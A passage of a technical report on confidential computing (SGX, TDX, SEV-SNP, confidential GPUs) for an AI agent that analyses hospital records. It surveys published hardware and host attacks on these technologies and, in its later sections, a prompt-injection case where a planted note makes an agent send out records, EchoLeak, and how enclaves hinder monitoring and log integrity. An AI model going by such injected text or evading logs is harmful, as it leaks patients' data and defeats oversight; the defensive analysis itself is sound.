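Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) divides the machine into four worlds. The hypervisor and ordinary virtual machines run in the Normal World, and confidential virtual machines, which Arm calls realms, run in the Realm World. The Secure World is for TrustZone, Arm's older technology for isolating sensitive software on phones and small devices. A program called the Monitor runs in the Root World and maintains a table that assigns every page of memory to a world. Cheng and colleagues point out that the hypervisor cannot change this table directly. Like TDX, CCA relies on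 a privileged program other than the hypervisor to control access to memory.

### What the hypervisor can still do

On all three platforms, the hypervisor still controls the guest's processor time and memory, as the kernel does for an enclave, and can stop the guest permanently. AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can always regain control, for example when a timer goes off, so a script stuck in an endless loop cannot keep the processor.

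The hypervisor can also observe when the guest stops, how long each operation takes and which memory pages the guest uses. Its other powers differ between Intel and AMD. The entries on clocks come from *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025).

| What the hypervisor tries | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Read private memory | It gets zeros | It gets encrypted bytes |
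| Overwrite private memory | The guest's next read reveals the damage | The processor blocks the write |
| Redirect a private page | Only the TDX module can change the table | The processor rejects the new page |
| Shift the guest's clock | The guest fails to resume | A guest with Secure TSC keeps the right time |

On AMD processors, the same data written to the same address always has the same encrypted form, so the encrypted bytes can reveal information about the data. Current processors can withhold these bytes from the hypervisor too, and a guest can refuse to start without this feature. AMD also lets a guest restrict which interrupts the hypervisor may send, though the hypervisor can still delay them.

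A guest sometimes needs information from the hypervisor, such as which features the processor has. In an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor reads the request from the guest's registers. Under SEV-SNP, the processor first raises an exception inside the guest. The guest kernel then copies only the necessary values into a shared page, hands control to the hypervisor and checks the reply. The kernel can compare processor features with a list in the guest's launch measurement, but it has no such list for data from a disk or network.

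As with SGX on newer servers, a SEV-SNP user still has to trust the cloud operator not to attack the running hardware with specialised equipment, as Asad and colleagues acknowledge.

### Opening a file inside a CVM

Suppose the agent operator puts `admissions.csv` on an encrypted virtual disk. The guest proves its identity to the hospital's key server through remote attestation and receives the disk key. The script then reads the file.

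1. As in a microVM, the guest kernel handles the `openat` call and requests numbered disk blocks if it needs them. In a CVM, the request has to go through shared memory.
2. The hypervisor fetches the encrypted blocks and places them in a shared buffer.
3. The guest kernel copies them into private memory and decrypts them with the disk key.

The copy in the last step is necessary because ordinary devices cannot access private memory. Newer processors offer trusted I/O, which lets a guest check a device's identity and firmware and then give the device direct access. The processor, the device and the guest must all support trusted I/O.

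In AMD's own tests on its third-generation EPYC server processors, SEV-SNP slowed a general benchmark by about 4% and a Java benchmark by about 2%.

### A guest kernel returns to the TCB

Like an SGX enclave, a CVM keeps the host kernel and the hypervisor out of the TCB for keeping the patient records secret. But its TCB includes a complete guest kernel, with its drivers and every program that runs as root. The processor doesn't protect these programs from one another unless the tenant sets up privilege levels or partitions. As in a microVM, a guest-kernel flaw such as Copy Fail could give the hospital's script root access. The script could then read the agent operator's access keys and anything else in the guest's memory.

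The guest kernel also has to withstand input from a misbehaving host. Reshetova and Bilbao distinguish malformed input, which could trigger a flaw in a driver, from well-formed input that is still harmful, such as a false time or predictable data for the random number generator. Linux therefore allows only a limited set of hardened drivers in TDX guests.

This exchange still favours the hospital in that fewer attackers can reach the guest kernel. Any tenant on a machine may be able to exploit a flaw in the host kernel, which the hospital cannot inspect or update. To exploit the guest kernel, an attacker has to run code in the guest or send it input. The agent operator can also leave unused modules out of the guest kernel. The agent's own code remains the greatest threat because it already runs in the guest.

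The hospital can check the guest kernel only if the attestation includes it. In SEV-SNP, the hypervisor gives the Secure Processor the guest's initial code, which is typically just the firmware that later loads the kernel. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) distinguishes between attestation of the platform's firmware, the guest kernel and selected programs that run on that kernel. Cloud providers do not always supply evidence for all three, so tenants often know little about the code that runs in their CVM.

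A cloud operator may supply some of the code inside a confidential virtual machine's (CVM's) trust boundary. Microsoft Azure puts a small program called a paravisor between the hypervisor and a mostly unmodified guest kernel, so that customers can move existing systems into a CVM with little effort. The paravisor runs inside the boundary that is supposed to exclude Microsoft as the operator, so customers who use it must trust Microsoft's code or find a way to review it.

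### How a GPU joins the boundary

The agent's language model receives the hospital's question and the first rows of the patient file. If the model runs on an ordinary GPU, these rows leave the CVM in a form the host can read. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, available on the H100 and newer GPUs such as the B200, extends the protection to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes this arrangement for B200 GPUs attached to a TDX guest.

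1. The GPU starts in confidential mode and produces its own attestation report. A verifier checks this report together with the quote from the CVM, and only then does the GPU release the keys for the connection.
2. NVIDIA's driver, inside the CVM, encrypts the model's weights and the prompt and puts them in shared memory. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it.
3. The driver sends its commands over a second encrypted channel to a small control processor on the GPU.
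4. If the model needs several GPUs, they encrypt the data they exchange with one another.
5. The model's answer returns to the CVM in encrypted form.

The host still carries the encrypted traffic and can observe its size and timing. It can also withhold the GPU. Disks, network connections and external tools remain outside the boundary, as does a model running on another company's servers. Within the boundary, the hospital now depends on NVIDIA's hardware, firmware and driver, as well as on the maker of the main processor.

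Most GPU programs run unchanged in confidential mode, but some development tools don't. NVIDIA disables detailed profiling and restricts precise timers in this mode because they could leak information.

### What a confidential GPU costs

Forough and colleagues cite a benchmark in which H100 GPUs processed 4–8% less work in confidential mode, and the loss was smaller for larger batches of requests. Asad and Grunseid compared B200 GPUs with and without protection on the same machine. They turned on TDX and the GPU's confidential mode together, so their figures include the overhead of both.

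| Workload on B200 GPUs | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Answering requests on one GPU, with one serving program as shipped | 35–39% |
| Answering requests on one GPU, with patches and better settings | under 1% |
| Answering requests on four GPUs, tuned | about 1.5% |
| Answering requests on eight GPUs, tuned | about 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Protection hardly slowed the calculations on the GPU, so most of the loss came from communication. Sending the GPU one command took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. In a test program that imitated one step of a language model, the processor sent 181 commands per step, and protection lengthened the step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. The extra time per command accounts for about 60% of that increase. When the program recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as a unit, protection added only 4%.

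Large transfers are slow because a single processor core encrypts the data for each GPU. This limits the rate to about 10 gigabytes per second, so loading 100 gigabytes of model weights takes about ten seconds. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study in which transfers between processor and GPU were an important source of overhead on NVIDIA's H100 generation, and another in which replacing one model with another took longer in confidential mode.

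Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company. They did not test whether the protection holds, and they left out the time for attestation and for starting the CVM. The H100 and B200 figures come from different software and models, so they don't show how much NVIDIA has improved its hardware.

The tested workloads did not include agents. The performance loss was high when a model read a long input and wrote a short answer, as an agent does when it reads a file and replies with one command. Agent operators should therefore measure the loss on their own workloads before assuming it will be 1–3%.

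### The four technologies compared

| | Intel SGX | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA confidential GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is enclosed | Part of one process | A whole virtual machine | A whole virtual machine | Work on the GPU and its connection to a CVM |
| Who is excluded | Host kernel, hypervisor, administrators and the rest of the process | Host kernel, hypervisor, administrators and other virtual machines | Host kernel, hypervisor, administrators and other virtual machines | The parties that the CVM excludes |
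| What is measured | The enclave's initial code and data | The guest's initial memory and Intel's TDX software | The guest's initial memory and AMD's firmware versions | The GPU's identity and firmware |
| Do an agent's usual tools run unmodified? | Rarely; Python needs a library operating system or similar support | Yes, with a suitable guest kernel | Yes, with a suitable guest kernel | Mostly; detailed profiling does not work |

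## How a malicious host attacks a trusted execution environment

An SGX enclave or a confidential virtual machine is supposed to protect its secrets even if an attacker controls the host kernel. In a dissertation on SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, Wilke (2025) explains that access restrictions are meant to stop attacks from software outside the TEE, and memory encryption is meant to stop physical attacks. Researchers have bypassed both. Each attack exploits a different assumption, which determines whether an update can restore the protection.

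### False answers to system calls

An enclave still relies on the kernel to handle its system calls, and programmers normally assume that the results are correct. *Iago Attacks* (Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) showed that a malicious kernel could exploit this assumption by choosing the integers that system calls return, causing a supposedly protected program to undermine its own security.

A kernel that gives the wrong date is a mild example, but it can still change the result. The hospital's script should leave out patients discharged in the past 30 days, because they still have time to return. Suppose 1,000 patients left earlier and 150 of them returned within 30 days, a rate of 15%. Another 100 left recently, and five have already returned. If the kernel gives a date one month ahead, the script includes the recent patients and reports 155 returns out of 1,100, or 14.1%. The hospital gets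 this wrong rate even though nobody has read a record or altered the script, and the enclave's measurement is still correct.

False answers about memory are more dangerous. If a program asks the host for new memory and receives an address it already uses, it may overwrite its own data. Shinde (2018) warns in *BesFS* that such attacks can execute arbitrary logic inside an enclave.

A library operating system, such as the one in Haven, handles many requests inside the enclave and checks the host's answers to the rest.

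| Request | Possible false answer | Check inside the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| More memory | An address already in use | The new range must not overlap memory in use |
| Data from a file | A byte count larger than the buffer | The count must not exceed the space available |
| Contents of a protected file | Altered or outdated contents | A cryptographic check value reveals changes, but detecting an old copy also requires a trusted version number |
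| Today's date | A date in the past or future | The enclave needs a signed time from a source it trusts |

The software at the boundary must also clean up the processor's registers and copy data safely in both directions. *A Tale of Two Worlds* describes this as the job of the enclave's runtime.

Shinde used a proof assistant to show that a file-system interface was safe against false results from the host. The proof took 118 lemmas and 3,676 lines of proof script. It covers only files, so a program that also relies on the host for the time or a network connection needs further checks.

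In a confidential virtual machine, the guest kernel answers the script's system calls, so a hostile host has to deceive that kernel first.

### What the host can observe

Encryption hides the contents of memory, but the host can still observe how a program uses that memory. In *Controlled-Channel Attacks*, Xu, Cui and Peinado (2015) used page faults to recover text documents and the outlines of images from protected programs, including programs running on Haven. The attack needed no flaw in the processor, because the operating system needs a page's address to load it.

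Suppose the hospital's script runs one routine for each patient who returned and another for each patient who did not. If the routines are on different pages, the host can tell from the sequence of page faults whether each patient in the file returned. An administrator who knows the order of the patients can then match the results to names.

The processor's caches can reveal finer detail. A cache line usually holds 64 bytes, so a 4,096-byte page contains 64 lines, and an attacker who can tell which lines a program used knows which parts of the page it accessed. Another tenant may be able to measure this too, but the host can measure it more precisely because it decides when each program runs.

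If the encryption is deterministic, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and an attacker can also learn from that. *HyperTheft*, a 2024 attack listed in a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, extracted the weights of AI models this way. AMD's ciphertext hiding option prevents the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, which blocks this attack from software but not from someone reading the memory bus.

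A program can avoid leaking its data to the host by using the same sequence of instructions and memory accesses whatever the data is. Programmers write cryptographic code this way to protect keys. An ordinary Python script does not do this, and an agent that writes one to count patients is unlikely to try. A processor update won't fix the leak, because the leak comes from the script's own memory accesses.

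### Processor flaws that exposed data and keys

SGX relies on the processor to block forbidden reads. To save time, however, processors use speculative execution: they execute some instructions before confirming that the program may execute them, and discard the results if it may not. The discarded work can leave traces in a cache, and an attacker can recover data from these traces by timing memory accesses.

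*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) used such a flaw to read enclave data from the processor's innermost cache and to extract the attestation key of Intel's Quoting Enclave. An attacker with that key could forge a quote, and the hospital might then send its decryption key to an ordinary program. Intel replaced the attestation keys and changed the processor's microcode (its internal code) to clear the cache when an enclave stops running. Hyperthreading, which runs two threads on one processor core, remained a risk because the threads share that cache. SGX attestation therefore also reports whether hyperthreading is on.

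In their review, Swidowski and colleagues describe similar flaws in TDX. One (CVE-2025-27572) let a malicious guest recover the TDX module's memory one bit at a time, so agent code that had taken over a guest kernel could have attacked the software that protects other guests. The hypervisor could exploit another (CVE-2025-32467).

Other attacks change what a protected program does. According to Unmitigated Risk, CacheWarp (2023) was the first software attack to break SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. Researchers at Germany's CISPA institute followed it with StackWarp. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes how a malicious host could move a guest's stack pointer, the register that marks the program's current place in its working memory. The researchers recovered a private RSA key by disturbing one signature calculation.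 They also bypassed password checks and ran code in the guest's kernel, all without reading the guest's memory directly.

Two more attacks on SEV-SNP take place while the server starts. During startup, the Secure Processor sets up the reverse map table, which records the owner of each memory page. Its writes travel over connections inside the chip, and motherboard firmware configures some of those connections. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as hostile, but SEV-SNP's protection still depended on part of that configuration.

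In Fabricked, the table's initial entries never reached memory, yet SEV-SNP reported a successful start. The hypervisor could then read and change a guest's memory. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the researchers could also make a malicious guest pass attestation as a trusted one. *Mior* (2026) achieved the same by sending the writes to a device the researchers controlled. The attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, even with ciphertext hiding on.

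*SKYFALL* exploits gaps in AMD's fixes for a group of flaws disclosed in July 2025. When a guest fails to start, some of its saved state can remain in a cache, where the hypervisor can recover it. The researchers obtained a disk-encryption key this way, but they had changed the test guest's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could instead interrupt the guest repeatedly, after small steps, until the key appeared in the registers.

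None of the four attacks requires tampering with the memory hardware. The requirements and fixes below come from Tom's Hardware and The Hacker News, including the latter's *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

| Attack on SEV-SNP | What the attacker must control | What the attacker gains | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Hypervisor and a thread running beside the guest | Control of the guest's execution | Microcode from July and October 2025 |
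| Fabricked, April 2026 | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | Guest memory and forged attestation | Firmware updates for three processor generations |
| Mior, November 2026 | Hypervisor, motherboard firmware and an attached device | Guest memory and forged attestation | Firmware dated 12 August; server makers due to receive a platform update in December |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | Hypervisor | Saved registers and some guest memory | Microcode dated 12 August; server makers due to receive a platform update in November |

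All four attacks target AMD, but this may partly reflect where researchers looked, so it is not good evidence that Intel's design is safer. The designs do differ in a relevant way, though. Intel supplies signed software to configure the equivalent connections for TDX and newer SGX servers, while AMD gives motherboard makers more freedom and has the Secure Processor check the result.

### TCB recovery

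A processor maker can correct many flaws with new microcode or firmware, but the cloud operator has to install it. Unless attestation includes the patch level, the hospital must trust the operator, the party it wants to exclude, to have done so. An update also doesn't help if an attestation key has already been stolen. TCB recovery addresses both problems by giving the corrected platform a new identity.

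1. The processor maker releases an update with a higher security version number.
2. The processor uses that number and a secret in the chip to derive a new attestation key. Software at the old version cannot derive this key.
3. The processor maker certifies the new key and marks the old version as out of date.
4. The hospital's verifier rejects quotes from the old version, including any that an attacker signs with a stolen old key.

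One way to derive such keys is a chain of hashes. The chip holds a root value for the highest possible version, and the value for each lower version is the hash of the one above:

`sₙ₋₁ = H(sₙ)`

Software at version 7 receives *s₇*. It can calculate *s₆* and recover data from the previous version, but it cannot calculate *s₈*, because nobody knows a practical way to reverse the hash. If the processor maker releases version 8 to fix a flaw, an attacker who stole *s₇* still cannot sign as version 8.

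The chain fails if an attacker obtains its root, because every later value is derived from it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the root seed for attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. With that seed, an attacker could sign attestation reports as an updated platform while running old firmware, so requiring a newer firmware version would not protect the hospital.

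A flaw in the update mechanism can also undermine recovery. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check microcode signatures (CVE-2024-56161). According to Unmitigated Risk, an attacker could load malicious microcode on a machine running SEV-SNP.

The hospital must also decide what to do before a fix reaches its server. Rejecting every out-of-date machine may stop the analysis for weeks, while accepting one exposes the records to a published attack. Partial measures sometimes help, and for StackWarp, one of its discoverers advised operators to temporarily disable hyperthreading for guests that need strong protection against changes. An update can't undo the theft of records that someone has already copied, so a hospital with no urgent need for the result should wait for the fix.

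### Attacks on the memory bus

Earlier work put the cost of tapping the wires between a server's processor and its memory at around $170,000. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that used far cheaper interposers, small circuit boards that fit between a memory module and its slot. A fourth attack followed in September 2026.

| Attack | Memory type | Technologies affected | Equipment | Result |
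|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Redirected memory accesses to corrupt or replay encrypted data |
| WireTap | DDR4 | SGX | Second-hand electronics | An attestation key within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Cryptographic keys, including attestation keys |
| DDRop | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | $159 in parts | Guest memory and forged attestation on TDX; more limited effects on SEV-SNP |

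The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks only observe traffic on the memory bus. Because the memory encryption is deterministic, an attacker can build a dictionary that matches encrypted values to their plaintext. The WireTap team, quoted in SecurityWeek, extracted a key from an SGX machine "in fully trusted status". The extraction took 45 minutes, according to SC Media.

TEE.fail extended this attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker must also control the host kernel, and the whole attack takes about three minutes. The Hacker News (2025) reports that some of the extracted attestation keys came from fully updated machines. TCB recovery does not solve this, because the attacker can repeat the attack on the new version and take the new key.

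The researchers also used the stolen keys to pass NVIDIA's attestation for confidential GPUs while running AI workloads without TEE protection. They did not have to break the GPU's own protection, because a verifier also relies on evidence from the processor. In the hospital's case, a model could process patient records on an unprotected GPU even though every check had passed.

Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with memory instead of just reading it. The Battering RAM interposer first behaves like an ordinary connection, then silently redirects protected addresses (The Hacker News, 2025). This let it bypass the fixes Intel and AMD had made after BadRAM, an attack the same team published in 2024. KU Leuven, the team's university, puts the interposer's cost at under 50 euros.

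DDR5's design prevents that kind of redirection, so *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) drops selected writes instead. The old data stays in memory and still decrypts correctly. The processor doesn't detect this because newer server designs lack the integrity tree of first-generation SGX, so they cannot check that memory holds the latest value written to it (freshness).

On TDX, the missing writes gave the attacker access to page tables that only Intel's TDX module should control. In TDX's default mode, the researchers could switch another tenant's virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory. The optional cryptographic integrity check protects other tenants' machines from this tampering, but does not stop an attacker from forging the measurement of their own virtual machine. That forgery alone could let the attacker get the records, because the hospital might send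 its key to the attacker's machine, believing it was running approved software.

#### The vendors' limits

Intel and AMD place these attacks outside their threat models. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the two DDR4 attacks affect only third-generation Xeon processors, while TEE.fail affects the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6. It adds that the newer research does not change Intel's position on such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, both companies gave the same reason for excluding DDRop, and no simple software patch can fix it.

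The practical case for this limit is that checking the freshness of all the memory in a large server would take extra storage and memory accesses, while many customers mainly fear software attacks. WireTap proposes measures that include avoiding deterministic encryption and adding more randomness to each encrypted block. Intel and AMD could build such protections into new processors, but customers would have to accept the overhead.

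Vendors' threat models treat the cloud operator's software as untrusted but leave out some physical attacks by the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, who owns the hardware. They are right about the promise, but that doesn't make the threat models inconsistent. A customer told only that a TEE "protects data from the cloud operator" may not realize that some physical attacks are excluded.

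### A hostile operator and a remote intruder

Current server TEEs cannot guarantee that the hospital's records stay secret from the cloud operator. The operator controls the hypervisor and firmware and can send a technician to the machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention the threats of rogue contractors, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel access. An attestation quote shows which software and patch level the platform reports, but not whether somebody has inserted a board next to the memory.

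A TEE still makes abuse harder. An operator who could otherwise copy memory from many virtual machines remotely needs either a usable software flaw or physical access to a server. That server doesn't always have to be the one the hospital rented, because an attacker can take an attestation key from their own computer and use it to make a different machine look genuine. The hospital can reduce this risk by accepting quotes only from processors that the cloud operator has registered in its data centres, which helps against an outsider but not against a dishonest operator.

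The hospital should run the analysis on hardware it controls if the records must stay secret from the operator even under legal pressure. If it only needs to keep out curious administrators, it could reasonably use a TEE run by an operator that limits and logs access to its servers.

TEEs are better suited to stopping a remote intruder who has gained root on the host. The intruder can't insert an interposer, and a current patch level closes the known software flaws that the vendor has fixed. Exploiting some of those flaws also requires control of the motherboard firmware, which root on the host does not always provide. The hospital should require the latest patch level before it releases the key, and repeat attestation during long analyses in case the vendor marks that level as out of date.

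Physical attacks can later become possible remotely, however. Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) describes an attack that changes the configuration chip on a memory module through software alone, whereas earlier attacks of this kind required physical access. The computer then registers more memory than it has, so two addresses can lead to the same data. The attack defeated Windows enclaves, which rely on Microsoft's hypervisor instead of a processor TEE, and it affected consumer memory modules without write protection. It does not show that SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP would fail in the same way, but server operators should check that their memory modules block such changes.

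Even on a fully updated server, the remote intruder can observe which memory pages the script uses. The hospital can reduce this leakage by having the agent operator supply a reviewed counting routine that processes every patient record the same way. The agent would then choose only the dates and departments, instead of writing the code that handles the records.

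## What an enclave does not stop its own code from doing

SGX protects an enclave from the rest of the machine, but it does much less to limit what code inside the enclave can do to that machine. The hospital's unreviewed script would run inside the enclave.

### Memory access in one direction

The rest of the process cannot read or write an enclave's memory, but enclave code has the same read and write access to memory outside the enclave as the rest of the process. Intel allowed this so that the enclave and the rest of the process could exchange data. Enclave code also chooses the address where the process continues after `EEXIT`.

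This arrangement suits a trustworthy enclave in an untrustworthy process, but agent code is often less trustworthy than the process that loads it. Suppose an operator runs an agent's script in an enclave inside the harness's process, and the harness keeps the operator's access keys in ordinary memory. The script could read those keys or change the harness's list of permitted internet domains. If the operator had run the script in a separate process without an enclave, the kernel would have prevented both.

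SGX doesn't separate the parts of an enclave from one another either. Intel tells developers that a bug in one component of an enclave may compromise the rest. If the agent operator uses a library operating system, the script shares memory with that system's table of open files and the hospital's decryption key. Python normally hides memory addresses from a script, but the `ctypes` module in its standard library can read any address in the process. An operator who wants to keep the key from the script has to remove such modules or put the key in a different enclave.

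A confidential virtual machine doesn't have this problem, because the guest kernel separates the script from other processes and the guest has no general access to the host's memory.

### The dispute over enclave malware

Costan and Devadas argued that an enclave gives malicious code no new way to attack the host. Some security practitioners went further, reasoning that an enclave, which cannot make system calls, can do only what the surrounding application lets it do, and that anyone could judge the danger by examining that application.

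In *Practical Enclave Malware with Intel SGX*, Schwarz, Weiser and Gruss (2019) accepted the first argument, except for side channels, and refuted the second by experiment. They wrote a harmless application that loaded a malicious enclave and gave it no way to call outside functions. The application used several standard defences against memory attacks. The enclave still used its access to the application's memory to make the application create a file and display a ransom message. The attack took 20.8 seconds on average. Its system calls came from the application, as normal ones would.

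The experiment relied on TSX, an Intel processor extension that let the enclave test unknown addresses without crashing. Without TSX, an attacker would need another way to find usable memory, but the enclave would still have the same access to that memory.

Intel replied that the research rested on assumptions outside SGX's threat model. According to SecurityWeek's *Intel SGX Can Be Abused to Hide Advanced Malware*, the company said that SGX does not guarantee that enclave code comes from a trusted source, and recommended using only software from trusted sources. An agent operator cannot follow this advice for a script that an agent has just written. In *Chip giant's hardware-based memory encryption feature open to abuse*, Gruss told The Daily Swig that SGX should be changed so that an application explicitly chooses which memory to share with an enclave.

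Küçük, Moyle and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, argue instead that an enclave makes malware weaker, because the malware then works only on machines with SGX, needs another program to start it and depends on the operating system for all input and output. They also point out that ordinary code can already read all of its own process's memory. Symantec's *Dispelling Myths Around SGX Malware* reports that the company reproduced the attack on Windows and that its existing products block it. Symantec sells those products and gives no measurements.

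Küçük and colleagues argue convincingly that criminals gain little from enclaves, especially since Intel removed SGX from consumer processors. For an agent operator, though, the experiment by Schwarz and colleagues is strong evidence against loading untrusted code into an enclave inside a process that holds valuable data. Symantec's products look for code that breaks out of an enclave, and they might not detect a script that sends patient records through a connection it is allowed to use.

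### SGXJail

Weiser, Mayr and colleagues (2019), in *SGXJail*, responded to enclave malware by moving the enclave out of the application's process.

1. The application starts a second process and loads the enclave there.
2. The two processes share a few pages of memory. Software on each side copies calls and their results through these pages, so the enclave can no longer reach the application's other data.
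3. A seccomp filter limits the second process to two system calls. One lets it wait for the application or wake it, and the other lets it exit.

The enclave can still take over the second process. Weiser and colleagues found no low-overhead way to prevent this, so they made the process useless to an attacker by keeping the application's data out of it and blocking it from opening files or network connections.

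SGXJail uses separate processes and system call filters, as containers do, and Weiser and colleagues compare their design to Docker. The kernel confines the enclave, and the processor protects the enclave from the kernel. The enclave needs no changes as long as it uses its declared interface.

The researchers measured the cost on a laptop with a 2.3-gigahertz processor.

| Work done by the enclave | Slowdown from SGXJail |
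|---|---|
| Calculation without outside calls | 0% |
| 10,000 outside calls per second of enclave work | Under 3% |
| 50,000 outside calls per second of enclave work | About 11% |
| 100,000 outside calls per second of enclave work | Under 20% |
| Writing encrypted files | Up to about 20% |

A call out of the enclave took 19,515 processor cycles instead of 13,438, a difference of about 2.6 microseconds. For code that makes 10,000 such calls per second of enclave work, this adds roughly 26 milliseconds to each second. The hospital's script reads one table and then calculates, so it would barely slow down.

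SGXJail does not protect against an overly permissive interface. If the harness offers the enclave a function that opens any file by name, the script can request the operator's key file, and the harness will use its own permissions to open it. SGXJail also does not stop an enclave from wasting processor time, for instance by mining cryptocurrency. It relies on the host's kernel to enforce the separation, so a kernel flaw could defeat the containment.

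*Towards Efficiently Establishing Mutual Distrust Between Host Application and Enclave for SGX* (2020) criticises the need for a separate process for each enclave, which it says scales poorly with many enclaves or threads. This seems a minor drawback for a single agent. Weiser and colleagues also proposed a hardware version, in which the processor would let an enclave use only marked pages and return only to a fixed point in the application. They expected almost no slowdown, but this is an estimate, since Intel would have to change its processors to support the design.

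### A script written after the measurement

SGXJail limits what the script can do to the application. The hospital also wants to know what the script will do with its records, but attestation provides little information about that. The processor measures an enclave once, at launch, and code that the enclave fetches later does not change its identity, as Küçük and colleagues note.

Suppose the agent operator launches an enclave with a Python interpreter and a statistics library. The hospital checks the quote, finds the expected measurement and releases its key. The agent then writes a script, which might count the patients who returned within a month or copy every record to an outside address. The measurement is the same either way, because it covers the interpreter and the library but not the script.

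Schwarz and colleagues warned that an attacker could exploit this gap by distributing a harmless-looking enclave that does nothing but fetch and decrypt malicious code after launch. Intel's original approval process would not have caught such an enclave, because Intel approved developers' signing keys and did not inspect each enclave. An interpreter that runs whatever an agent writes works in much the same way, even though its operator means no harm.

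The gap also affects sealed data. The processor derives the usual sealing key from the enclave's launch identity, so two scripts that run in identical enclaves on the same processor can get the same key. A malicious script might then decrypt what an earlier one stored. According to Küçük and colleagues, a newer SGX feature can include the fetched code's identity when deriving the key, although the enclave's attested identity stays the same.

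The measured software can also hash each script before it runs and put the hash in the message field of the enclave's report. Like the evidence from a virtual TPM, the hash shows which script ran but not whether it was harmless. If patient records later appear on the internet, investigators can check whether that script sent them.

A better use of attestation is to check the software that confines the script. The hospital can review an interpreter and a sandbox once, then use each attestation quote to confirm that those same versions are running. If the sandbox blocks network connections and returns only a short result, the hospital can rely on those limits whatever the agent writes. Ryoan, a research system for running untrusted code on secret data, puts a sandbox inside the enclave for this purpose.

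### A misdirected agent in a working enclave

An agent may have the wrong goal even if the interpreter and the hardware work perfectly. Forough and colleagues write that a TEE "will faithfully execute" the behaviour of an agent that is badly specified or optimised for an unsafe objective. They trace the problem to how agents differ from ordinary cloud services, where the code determines what the program does and is separate from the data it processes. An agent's model chooses actions based on its input, so anyone who writes part of that input can influence the choice.

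One example is EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot leak sensitive data without any action by the user. Encrypting Copilot's memory would not have stopped this, because Copilot itself released the data.

A planted note in a patient's record could have the same effect at the hospital. Even with a correct measurement and an up-to-date processor, the enclave would decrypt the records and the script would send them.

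Forough and colleagues list several problems that confidential computing leaves unsolved. Applied to the hospital's analysis, they might look like this.

| Problem | Example | What could help instead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A planted note makes the agent send out the records | Defences in the agent's software and limits on where it can send data |
| False or misleading input | A genuine, attested database returns wrong discharge dates | Checking the data against another source |
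| Tampering before measurement | Someone altered the model's weights during training | Records of how the developer trained and built the system |
| Loss of service | The cloud operator delays attestation or stops the enclave | A second provider |
| Misuse after release | An outside service receives the result and publishes it | Access controls and rules for the recipient |

Attestation helps against some false inputs by showing that a reply came from the expected software, but it cannot show that the reply is true. Confidential computing can make loss of service more likely, because the analysis also depends on the attestation service and, in an enclave, on a limited amount of protected memory.

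The hospital's agent may also delegate part of the work to a second agent. Each can attest its software to the other, but the hospital's instructions pass between them as ordinary text, which either agent may misread or change. Forough and colleagues say that no standard mechanism proves that the final action stayed within what the user authorised.

### What security tools can no longer see

An enclave hampers human analysts as well as memory scanners. Virus Bulletin's *SGX* (2014) warned that an enclave with debugging turned off would look like one "giant instruction" to a debugger. Analysts often observe suspicious programs by running them in a virtual machine, but the article says this would not work for enclaves because software cannot meaningfully emulate them.

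Weiser and colleagues point out that giving approved security tools access to an enclave would defeat its purpose. Costan and Devadas suggested that enclaves which load code at run time should have to include a program that analyses that code. Weiser and colleagues doubt that this would work, because somebody would have to choose the analysis program, keep it up to date and make sure it did not leak the enclave's secrets.

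Küçük and colleagues argue that the loss is smaller than it seems, because modern security tools already detect malware mainly by its behaviour, which the host can still observe. Weiser and colleagues counter that judging an enclave by its input and output produces false alarms and misses attacks.

A large theft by the hospital's script would be easier to notice than a small one, because encryption hides the contents of a transmission but not its size or destination. Several gigabytes would stand out from a script that should return one percentage, but one patient's diagnosis would not if the script hid it in a reply of the usual size to the usual address.

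Software inside the boundary therefore has to log which files the script opened and what it sent. The library operating system could do this in an enclave, and the guest kernel could in a confidential virtual machine. These logs may contain patient data, so the software should encrypt them for the hospital before they leave the boundary. It should also number the entries, because the host carries the logs and could drop some.

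The script may be able to alter the logs too. In an enclave, it shares memory with the software that writes them, and in a confidential virtual machine, it could alter them after taking over the guest kernel. Sending each entry to the hospital as soon as it is written protects the record up to the takeover, but the hospital cannot trust any entry written after that.

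## Running a sandbox inside a trusted execution environment

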